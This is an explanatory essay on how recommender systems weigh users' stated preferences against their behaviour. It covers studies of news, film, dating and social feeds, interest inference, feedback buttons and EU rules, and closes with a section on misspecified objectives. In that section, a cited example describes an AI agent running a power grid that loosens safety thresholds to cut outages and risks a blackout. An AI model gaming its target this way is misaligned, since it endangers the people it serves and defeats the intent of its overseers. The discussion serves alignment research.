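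Even so, the labels missed much of what people read and included much that they rarely read. The app stores a weight for each category in a user's profile, and on average the three categories a user clicked most held only 26% of the weight.

This is likely because much news reading has little to do with lasting tastes. Ruth may open a story about a flood because it is at the top of the screen, or because her sister lives near the flood. Headline sections accounted for 65% of clicks, and these clicks matched people's profiles less well than clicks in the app's category sections.

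The comparison may also overstate how well the labels predict reading. The app personalises its recommendations, so a user who ticks "politics" may see more politics and click on more of it. The audit doesn't isolate this effect. It was probably small for the recommended lists, since only 11.3% of the clicks the audit could check were on articles in that day's list, but a profile could affect other parts of the app too. The records also contain only the latest version of each profile, so a user who started reading about science in March and ticked "science" in April would count as a successful prediction.

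### Asking for variety

People can describe not only the topics they want but also the mix. In *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023) tested this with 106 people and a film recommender. In each of eight sessions, participants saw one list of the films that best fitted their earlier choices and another that balanced fit against novelty and diversity, using weights they could adjust with sliders. They picked the films they would consider watching that night and rated each list from one to five stars.

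Participants picked 37% of the films on lists made for fit alone, compared with 26% and 19% on balanced lists made by two different methods. They gave the fit-only lists an average of 3.2 stars, and the balanced lists 2.7 and 2.3. Even within a balanced list, people tended to choose the less novel and less varied films. Those who had asked for more diversity than the median participant picked fewer films from the balanced lists than the rest did (2.5 on average, compared with 3.3), and liked these lists less.

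Dokoupil and colleagues suggest that people overstated their taste for diversity. But participants may also have understood the sliders differently from how the software used them. If so, they may have known what they wanted. The software counted a film as novel if few people had rated it, and two films as diverse if their patterns of ratings differed. Ruth might ask for novelty because she wants a film she hasn't seen, and get an obscure one. Participants who said the films were new to them had seen lists that scored only slightly higher on the software's measure of novelty.

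The later sessions also give some support to what people had declared. Participants who took an above-median share of their picks from the balanced lists in the first three sessions gave an average of 2.9 stars in the remaining five, compared with 2.6 for the others. The picks were not randomised, and the sessions followed one another without a break, so this only hints that variety makes people more satisfied later. If it does, their early picks were a poor guide to how satisfied they would be.

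### Ideal partners and real ones

Dating products ask people to describe the partner they want and use the answers to suggest matches. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether these descriptions predict attraction.

Eastwick and Finkel (2008) report the best-known negative result in *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited*. Before a speed-dating event, participants said how much they cared about a partner's looks and earning prospects. The men put more emphasis on looks and the women on earnings, as in earlier research. But these stated preferences did not predict what attracted each person at the event. Looks and earning prospects were about as closely related to romantic interest for women as for men.

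Li, Yong and colleagues defend stated preferences in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*. Sng, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* that speed-dating events may include too few people at the low end of a trait. If everyone at an event has a decent job, a person who would never date someone without one has no chance to show it. When the researchers corrected for this, people's choices came closer to their stated ideals.

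In the same way, if every hotel Ruth sees has a lift, her bookings contain no evidence of how she feels about stairs.

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) was a later and much larger study, covering 10,358 people in 43 countries and using 35 traits. The researchers had to address a flaw in many earlier studies, which had simply correlated a person's ideals with their partner's traits. Nearly everyone wants a kind partner, and people who are happy with their partner tend to describe them as kind, so a high correlation may show only that people like partners with good qualities.

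The remedy is to subtract the averages. Suppose people on average rate the importance of kindness at 9 out of 10, humour at 7 and ambition at 6, while Ruth rates them at 9, 9 and 4. Her kindness rating equals the average, so it no longer counts. The corrected measure tests whether Ruth is happier with a partner who is funnier and less ambitious than most.

On this measure, people whose partners matched their ideals one standard deviation better rated those partners 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. The difference fell to 0.11 after the researchers adjusted for how well the partner fitted what people in general want. The difference was about as large for people who had described their ideals before the relationship began.

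Preferences for single traits were much weaker predictors, with an average effect of 0.04. People who said a trait mattered greatly responded to it only slightly more than people who said it mattered little. So comparing long profiles may help a dating app predict whom a user will like, but filtering on one trait helps very little. As with speed dating, the effects might be larger if more people had tried dating someone who lacked what they considered essential.

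People also misjudged how much particular traits affected them. Both sexes, especially women, underestimated the importance of looks. Men underestimated the importance of earning potential, while women overestimated it.

*A Critical Review of the Literature*, which covers research on choosing long-term partners, reports that stated preferences predict interest in hypothetical partners but not in people met face to face. Judging a dating profile is more like judging a hypothetical partner than meeting someone in person. Labels could therefore predict well which profiles Ruth taps but poorly whom she wants to meet again. If developers judged the labels by taps, they would miss this problem.

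### When people do what they say they don't want

None of these comparisons shows whether to trust the labels or the behaviour when they differ. If Ruth ticks "science" and then reads about celebrities, a product's designers could conclude that she doesn't care about science, or that the product should stop tempting her with celebrity stories.

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman examined four months of records from an online DVD rental service. Customers ordered films in advance and could keep them as long as they liked. They kept documentaries and other worthy films longer than action films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in the reverse order if they had rented the worthier one first.

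The customers seem to have ordered films they hoped they would want to watch at the weekend. But the records don't show whether they would have been glad to watch the documentary or had misjudged what they would enjoy after a day's work. The difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience with the service, so some may have learned to predict better what they would want to watch.

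Asking people about the particular things they saw gives more direct evidence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Users then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

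Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the plain timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the plain timeline's, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, and its choices overall were more hostile to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so time spent was a misleading measure of whether they wanted these political tweets.

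A topic label wouldn't have solved this. Someone who ticks "politics" and reads a lot of politics has chosen a label that matches their behavior, but may still dislike the angry tweets that a feed chooses on that basis.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person said they wanted. The resulting feeds had less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's, mostly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking the less hostile tweet first when two were equally wanted reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views in this way. A real platform would have far more tweets to choose from, so it might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

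### Which behaviour?

"Revealed preference" can refer to many different actions, and some fit people's stated values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). They compared how highly each person ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with how strongly posts expressed those values. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 that they were opposite.

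| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts the person follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reposted by the person | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the person | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the person | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Following, liking and reposting agreed fairly well with what people said they valued, but replying didn't, probably because people often reply to argue. Yet according to code the company published in 2023, the feed could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they object to and the feed then shows them more such posts.

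They haven't tested that loop experimentally, and the figures for likes, reposts and replies rest on 961 actions by 149 people. In a second study, the feed's figure for Republicans was slightly positive. But the results suggest that the gap between what people say they want and what they do depends partly on the company's weights, as the order of Ruth's cookery and hill-walking videos did. A feed that gave more weight to reposts would also follow revealed preferences, and might come much closer to the stated ones.

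### How people explain the gap

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young Americans answered questions about their own inconsistencies. They had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't react to them more often.

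The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one. They also set a generous threshold, counting a gap whenever someone reacted to a type of low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gave one coin had hardly rejected that type of news.

The participants' explanations are more useful. One had liked a single conspiracy post and then received a flood of them, though they hadn't meant the like as a request for more. Another thought that many users have no strong preference. A third said that people might feel liberal on some days and different on others. If so, a stated preference and a click could each be accurate at the time, even if they disagreed.

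### Two sets of preferences in one person

If people sometimes act against their own wishes, a company can harm them even when it is trying to help. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped somebody would take the bowl away.

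Their model divides a person into an impulsive side and a reflective side. Suppose Ruth is watching short videos. While her reflective side is interested, each video is worth v to her on average. To watch each one, she gives up c, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, her reflective side still wants more with probability q. Once it stops wanting more, further videos are worth nothing to her.

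Ruth can't necessarily stop at that point, because her impulsive side reacts faster. With probability p, a video grabs it and she goes straight on to the next one. Her reflective side can close the app only after a video that doesn't grab her. On average, then,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − c)/(1 − q) − pc/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos Ruth wanted and the second covers the ones she watched because she couldn't stop. Both kinds of video make the visit longer, but the second kind reduces her benefit. If she expects the total benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app.

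For example, let c = 1, v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, so that Ruth wants ten videos on average and gains 0.3 from each. Suppose the company then makes the videos harder to stop watching but no better.

| Chance that a video pulls her on (p) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that measures only visit length will think that each change down to the fourth row is an improvement. In that row, Ruth watches the most videos and gets nothing from them, and one more change makes her quit.

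This happens for any values of v, c and q at which Ruth would use the app at all. As long as her benefit is positive, raising p lengthens her visits, so a company that can change only p maximises viewing by raising it until her benefit reaches zero.

Longer visits can also mean that Ruth benefits more. If the company instead kept p at 0 and found videos that held her reflective interest for longer, so that she wanted 13 on average, she would also watch 13 per visit. Her benefit would be 3.9 instead of 0, but the company couldn't tell the two cases apart from the length of her visits.

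Removing the temptation isn't always best either. Suppose the videos that pull Ruth on are also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. Her benefit then rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 0.5, before falling to 0 at about p = 0.87. Her visits lengthen throughout, from 10 videos to 11 and then to more than 16, so a company that maximises viewing helps her up to a point.

The company in this model wants to maximise Ruth's benefit but wrongly assumes that she watches only what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed for the user would have the same problem if it could learn only from her activity. A personal agent that inferred Ruth's wishes from her habits would also have this problem.

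In the model, the decision to open the app is stronger evidence because it comes from the reflective side. If Ruth keeps coming back, she expects some benefit, but the company still can't tell whether it is large or close to zero. In practice, many people also open apps out of habit, which would weaken even this evidence.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's real preferences are those of their reflective side. This is reasonable for someone who regrets eating crisps, but not everyone who ticks "science" and then reads about celebrities has given in to temptation.

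Some people choose a label because they want to be the kind of person it describes, or to look like one. Ticking "science" takes a second, so they don't have to weigh the effort of spending an evening reading about it. Ruth may also have a good reason to read celebrity news after work but be slightly embarrassed to list it.

The news studies suggest that people may recommend balanced news more readily than they want to read it. When the young Americans designed a feed for an invented person, they included about as wide a mix of political sources as a feed ranked by engagement. But when the Twitter users rated tweets for themselves, they mostly rejected those from the other side. However, the two groups and the posts they saw were very different.

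Behaviour can also reveal a new interest before a person updates their profile, and it is much more detailed than a label. A year of clicks on health stories can show whether a reader is interested in running injuries or hospital funding, even if the reader has never stated that preference.

In some of these studies, people rated recommendations learned from behaviour above those based on their stated choices. They gave more stars to the film recommender's fit-based lists, which relied on earlier picks, than to the lists that followed the sliders. Twitter users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones from accounts they had chosen to follow.

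Companies can combine stated preferences with data on behavior, as Meta does with its model trained on survey answers. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking with survey answers about individual posts can make people more likely to keep using a service. These answers are also stated preferences, but they concern something the person has just seen, so they are harder to confuse with what the person aspires to.

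The evidence favours using people's behaviour to choose among many similar things, and using what they say they want to set limits on that choice. Clicks are a reasonable way to find out which cookery videos Ruth enjoys. But if she has asked the app to stop after ten, her willingness to watch more is no reason to think she has changed her mind.

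## Interests assigned by the system and whether corrections hold

Software inferred most of the interests in Ruth's profiles from her behaviour, such as finishing a video, liking it or quickly swiping past. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) sets out a typical rule for how much evidence an interest needs: at least two deliberate actions, such as liking or saving a video, or at least three videos watched at length, or one deliberate action and two watched videos. More than three skips or two dislikes rule it out. Watching counts for less because people get distracted or let the next video play by itself.

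Trattner gives an example of how this goes wrong. A friend is waiting for test results for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it and open every headline promising a new treatment. The results are reassuring and you move on, but your feed may keep showing you content about the illness. Under the rule above, three videos were enough for the system to list it as one of your interests.

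Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because worried people watch a lot. If they finish these videos as often as people with a lasting interest do, no threshold based on finished videos will separate the two groups. Saves and shares have the same problem, since someone who is worried might well save a video about a treatment and send it to a friend.

### How often the guesses are right

Facebook has long let users see the interests it assigns them for advertising, but 74% of US users in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2019 didn't know the list existed. After looking at their own, 59% said it described them at least somewhat accurately and 27% said it didn't.

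Users of Meta's newer CLEAR system said 88.5% of the interests it assigned them were accurate, but "cookery" can be an accurate label even if the user finds half the cookery videos in the feed dull. In January 2026, Meta published figures for individual videos on Facebook Reels. It asked randomly chosen users who had just seen a video, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converted the answers to yes or no.

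Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users agreed with that share of the matches the rules picked out. A new model, which Meta trained on the survey answers, reached 63.2%. Recall, the share of all true matches that the system finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together, these figures reveal how many of the videos matched people's interests in the first place. With accuracy A, precision P and recall R, the share is

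(1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

Both the old and the new figures give about 39%.

| Per 1,000 rated videos | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picked as matches | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly picked as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, so the earlier rules were only nine points better than chance. Guessing that no video matched would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules. Meta says a good match depends on topic and on other qualities, such as a video's sound, production style and mood.

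The survey model is a small addition to the main ranking model. It takes the main model's predictions of likes, watching and so on, and estimates the probability that the user would say the video matches their interests. This lets Meta apply a few thousand answers a day to videos that nobody has rated. The estimate then goes into the final ranking formula, much like another predicted reaction in the weighted sum that ranked Ruth's hill-walking video. A high estimate raises a video modestly and a low one demotes it. Meta also uses the model during retrieval, to reorder a person's inferred interests and look for more candidate videos.

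In randomised tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If these are relative changes, a 39% share of matching videos would rise to about 41%, so most videos still wouldn't match. Some improvement in the ratings was to be expected, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey question. Because engagement rose too, the test doesn't show whether Meta would have kept a model that improved ratings but reduced engagement.

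A survey can at least separate worry from interest if worried people say the video doesn't match their interests. Its results also depend on who answers. If 40% of viewers like a certain kind of video and are twice as likely to respond as the rest, 57% of the responses will be favourable. Meta weights the answers to correct for this, and *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* addresses the same problem in another large recommender that learns from surveys.

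### Interests inferred by language models

Language models can now list a person's interests from their history, as CLEAR's does. Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested eight models on this task. Each model had to cite the events behind every interest, and a second model removed irrelevant citations. The researchers then checked whether the remaining events satisfied the evidence rule. For 593 real users, they also compared the listed interests with those the users had reported in a survey. The table shows five of the eight models.

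| Model | Inferred interests that met the evidence rule | Inferred interests that users had reported | Reported interests that the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25% | 57% | 66% |

Even the best model's list of interests differed from the user's own about four times in ten. Some of the interests that only the model listed may be real ones that users forgot to report.

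The evidence rule and the users' answers also disagreed. Fewer than a third of the interests GPT-OSS-120B assigned met the rule, but users had reported nearly twice as many of them. Either the model guessed well from little evidence, or the rule is too strict. The researchers didn't try other thresholds. Across the eight models, scores based on the rule and scores based on users' answers had a rank correlation of 0.67, which could still be chance with so few models.

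Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is missing real interests rather than inventing false ones. This fits their tests on synthetic histories, where 82% of DeepSeek-R1's interests met the rule but covered only 44% of the interests that any of the models could support. It fits the results for real users less well, because most models had trouble both finding real interests and avoiding false ones.

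Most of the interests that failed had too few supporting events. The thresholds were in the prompt, so the models failed largely because they miscounted. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably count better.

### What "Not interested" does

People who keep seeing unwanted videos can usually press a button to object. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. Its browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Depending on a volunteer's randomly assigned group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals or nothing at all. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many recommendations of similar videos each signal prevented:

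- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- Removing the video from the watch history: 29%
- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

Similar videos were fairly rare to begin with. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of later recommendations resembled a given rejected video when the button sent no signal. Someone who sees 200 recommendations a day would still get about four or five similar videos.

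YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics, which it said could create echo chambers. A spokesperson quoted by Mezha said "Not interested" removes a single video. If so, the button may have worked as designed, but many people who press it probably expect it to do more.

A second test from the same year got a very different result. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic. Some accounts then repeatedly clicked "Not interested" on a homepage video about that topic and refreshed the page. On average, this removed 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations but had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

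Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The automated accounts did nothing but object repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally and may have watched videos similar to those they had objected to. Few people would object as often as the software did. In a survey of 300 US users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know the button existed.

### When a topic comes back

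*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok in a similar way and also looked at what happens afterwards. Automated accounts first watched every video on cooking, fitness or sports betting to establish an interest in that topic. The researchers then copied each account's history to new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. In a first test, they measured how many of the next 200 videos were about cooking.

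| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Pressing "Not interested" on TikTok can outweigh watching. It cut cooking videos by 84%, to about the level in a feed with no personalisation. However, TikTok hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press.

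In the main experiment, some accounts stopped objecting after 200 videos and went back to watching everything on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept objecting. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, compared with 5 of 15 for accounts that had used "Not interested", including one of the five runs on sports betting.

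Whether a relapse is a failure depends on the person. Someone who was tired of recipes in March but watches every one in April has probably changed their mind, and TikTok is right to show them more. Someone trying to stop gambling may watch gambling videos just as eagerly but still badly want the earlier request to hold. The accounts' behaviour was the same in both cases, so TikTok would need to know what the user meant by "Not interested" to tell them apart.

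These percentages may not stay accurate for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes.

### Buttons that name the reason

A "Not interested" button doesn't record whether the user objects to the topic, the creator or the tone. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta has tested in which a language model reads a post and writes buttons with specific reasons, such as a subtopic or a style. The user's choice updates a written profile, and a second, smaller model scores how well each candidate post fits that profile.

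The final score is

s = α × fit + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

where α is the weight of the user's requests. Posts whose fit falls below a threshold are removed before ranking.

The values of α and the threshold aren't public, but an invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose α is 0.3 and Ruth has asked for fewer videos about an illness. One such video has a fit of −0.3 and predicted engagement of 0.9, so it scores 0.54. A cookery video with a neutral fit of 0 and predicted engagement of 0.7 scores 0.49. The illness video still ranks first despite her request, but with a threshold of −0.2, the system would drop it.

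Meta compared the new buttons with fixed options such as "spam" over several months. When both kinds were equally prominent, people used the new ones for 76% of all presses. Because a popular button might not improve the feed, Meta also tested the new buttons without the software that acts on them.

| Change compared with the ordinary feed | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
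| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Engagement with new interests | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The buttons alone brought no significant improvement. The full system's gains were small, perhaps because the figures seem to cover everyone in the test and most people rarely use such controls. The gains could be much larger for people who do use them.

Meta's ordinary ranking models apparently made little use of what people had asked for. They predicted almost the same chance that a user would press "Show less" whether or not a post fitted that user's written profile.

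### Should a removal last?

Trattner argues that when a user explicitly removes or pauses a topic, that choice should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't cancel it. Users should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to find out what will replace it. Trattner would let later behaviour change the effect of softer requests, such as "show less". In CLEAR, deletions already last, but only in the list of interests.

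One objection is that preferences drift. A person who removed "babies" during a painful year may be pregnant the next, and may not remember the setting. But a single view is poor evidence of such a change. Suppose Ruth has excluded the illness and then watches a video about it that her sister sends. Suppose also that 5% of people in her position have changed their minds, that 80% of those would watch, and that 30% of the others would watch anyway. The chance that Ruth has changed her mind is then

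(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 12%

After three such videos it reaches 50% if each view is independent evidence, but one new scare could explain all three. Even at 50%, asking Ruth would be safer than quietly restoring the topic.

Giving a request an end date deals with drift more directly. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, lets people apply a request for one, three or seven days, according to Emerging Pictures' *Social Media's Next Evolution*. Seven days is short for a family illness and much too short for someone avoiding gambling, so users would need longer options too.

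Another objection is that software misclassifies posts, and lasting removals make those mistakes last. In a check against human labels, about a quarter of the posts that Shape Your Feed's model classed as fitting a user's preferences didn't fit, and the model missed about a quarter of those that did. If a filter for illness videos were equally imprecise, about one in four of the videos it removed would be about something else, and Ruth wouldn't know. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect, and wants platforms to show how they have interpreted a request so that users can correct misreadings. A list of recently removed posts would help with this, and would also let Ruth notice if she wanted the topic back.

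Both objections are good reasons to make removals easy to review and undo. They are weaker reasons to let a feed overrule them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people some control over recommenders, but mostly over the feed as a whole. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users choose and switch between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. As Trattner notes, neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

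In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice of feed until the user changed it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the non-profiled feed hard to find and switched people back to the profiled one. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that the court considered the automatic switch a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own choices. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

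Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, 2026) and lost its appeal in March. The ruling protects a user like Ruth in Utrecht if she turns profiling off, but it doesn't establish that Meta has to keep honoring her request for no more illness videos.

EU policy goes further for children. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent feed resets and feedback controls with lasting effects. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission takes them into account when judging whether a platform meets its duties to protect minors.

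On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal covers manipulative interfaces and addictive design, and would let people turn off addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Trattner similarly warns that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open their settings. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on the proposal before it can become law.

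## Treating a label as the objective or as evidence of one

A feed could follow every interest Ruth ticks and every topic she removes and still serve her badly, because her labels leave out most of what she cares about. A target that omits things people care about is one of the oldest forms of what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the task of getting software to pursue what people want. King Midas did want gold, but he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, without making an exception for food, and he starved.

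When Ruth taps "Get fit", an app can make fitness its objective and look for the plan that would make her fittest. Or it can treat the tap as evidence of what she wants, and look for a plan that would suit the kinds of people who tap "Get fit".

### What happens to everything the target omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L things and software whose target includes only J of them (J < L). The person always wants more of each thing, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The software keeps changing the world to raise its target as high as possible.

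Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (d). The overall value is their sum, and users' limited attention restricts how much of each is possible:

value = a + b + c + d, where a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement in the target. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible path from there, with invented starting values.

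| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises all the way down the table, but the overall value peaks in the third row and ends lower than it started. In the first row, gaining a point of revenue means losing about a seventh of a point of diversity, which is a good trade. In the fifth row it means losing about seven points, but the software still makes the trade because diversity isn't in its target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that overall value rose and then fell whichever two of the four things they put in the target.

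If the process settles, everything the target omits provably ends up at its lowest possible level. If any diversity were left, the software could still trade a little of it for revenue, so the process wouldn't have settled.

The lowest level in the table is zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that overall value can fall below any given level, whatever the incomplete target contains, under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each extra unit of something is worth less and less relative to what must be given up for it. The second is that at least one thing the target omits can get bad enough. Ruth's knee probably meets this condition, since an app that optimized only her stamina could increase it slightly with a workout that hurts her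 knee and ruins her holiday.

### When an incomplete target does no harm

The proof concerns software that optimizes its target as far as possible. An app that chooses among 50 ordinary workouts may never optimize beyond the third row of the table, and up to that point the incomplete target helps.

The result also changes if the software can hold everything outside its target constant, because any gain in the target is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do, since the list of things to hold constant is long and partly unknown. An app could protect Ruth's knee, for example, if it had a record of it.

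Another option is to change the target often. At each step, the person picks the things that matter most, and the software works on those until the next update. In the table, the designer would switch the target to diversity and well-being once revenue and engagement had caught up. This guarantees improvement only if the software changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and never sacrifices anything for no gain. Without the second condition, the best guarantee comes from switching the software off immediately. Combining frequent updates with protection for everything outside the target leads to the best possible outcome, shown in the third row. By contrast, a training app that keeps the same goal until the user changes it, as Fitbod does, relies on the user to notice when the goal has stopped helping.

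Two more recent works examine how hard software can safely push. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a fixed target needs before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that the agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between the lowest value that counts as safe and the value the agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary target. If these values are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the best, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the target needs at least 2.3 million bits, while a choice from a menu of eight provides at most three bits.

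Such an agent has far more options than a fitness app. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, an agent running a power grid's software has a target of fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a huge blackout. The calculation also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others, or nothing about those outside a known group of similar outcomes. This is probably too pessimistic for people like Ruth, whose dislike of one painful workout is good evidence about many others.

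Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about what someone wants can provide a target that improves on acting with no information, as long as the agent doesn't optimize for it too strongly. Developers already limit optimization by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or by stopping its training early.

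*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that, when developers train language models, errors in the target do the most harm when they affect the best responses. When a target reversed the order of the best responses, results looked acceptable under light optimisation but collapsed as optimisation increased. A feed is vulnerable to the same errors, because people see only the few videos with the highest scores.

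### Reading a goal as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a stated goal as evidence of the real one. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a destination quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, which her instructions don't cover, it drives into the lava.

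On Alice's test maps, a goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so her instructions are no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more generally that people tend to choose a stated goal to the extent that it works well in the situations they have in mind.

When Ruth tapped "Get fit", she was probably picturing walks and bicycle rides. In that setting, "get fit" and "get fit without hurting my knee" lead to the same workouts. So her tap doesn't show that she would accept jumping and sprinting.

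The researchers tested the idea in simulations. The robot's goal came from maps of dirt and grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. Robots that took the goal literally often crossed the lava. Robots that considered other goals Alice might have meant, and chose a route acceptable even under the worst of them, mostly avoided it. They did so even without a lava detector, because lava's sensor readings were unlike anything in the original maps.

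The agents did worse when the software first sorted every square into a known terrain type, because it then counted some lava as the destination. A profile label can cause a similar problem. Once the app has filed Ruth under "Get fit", nothing in her record shows that she is an unusual case.

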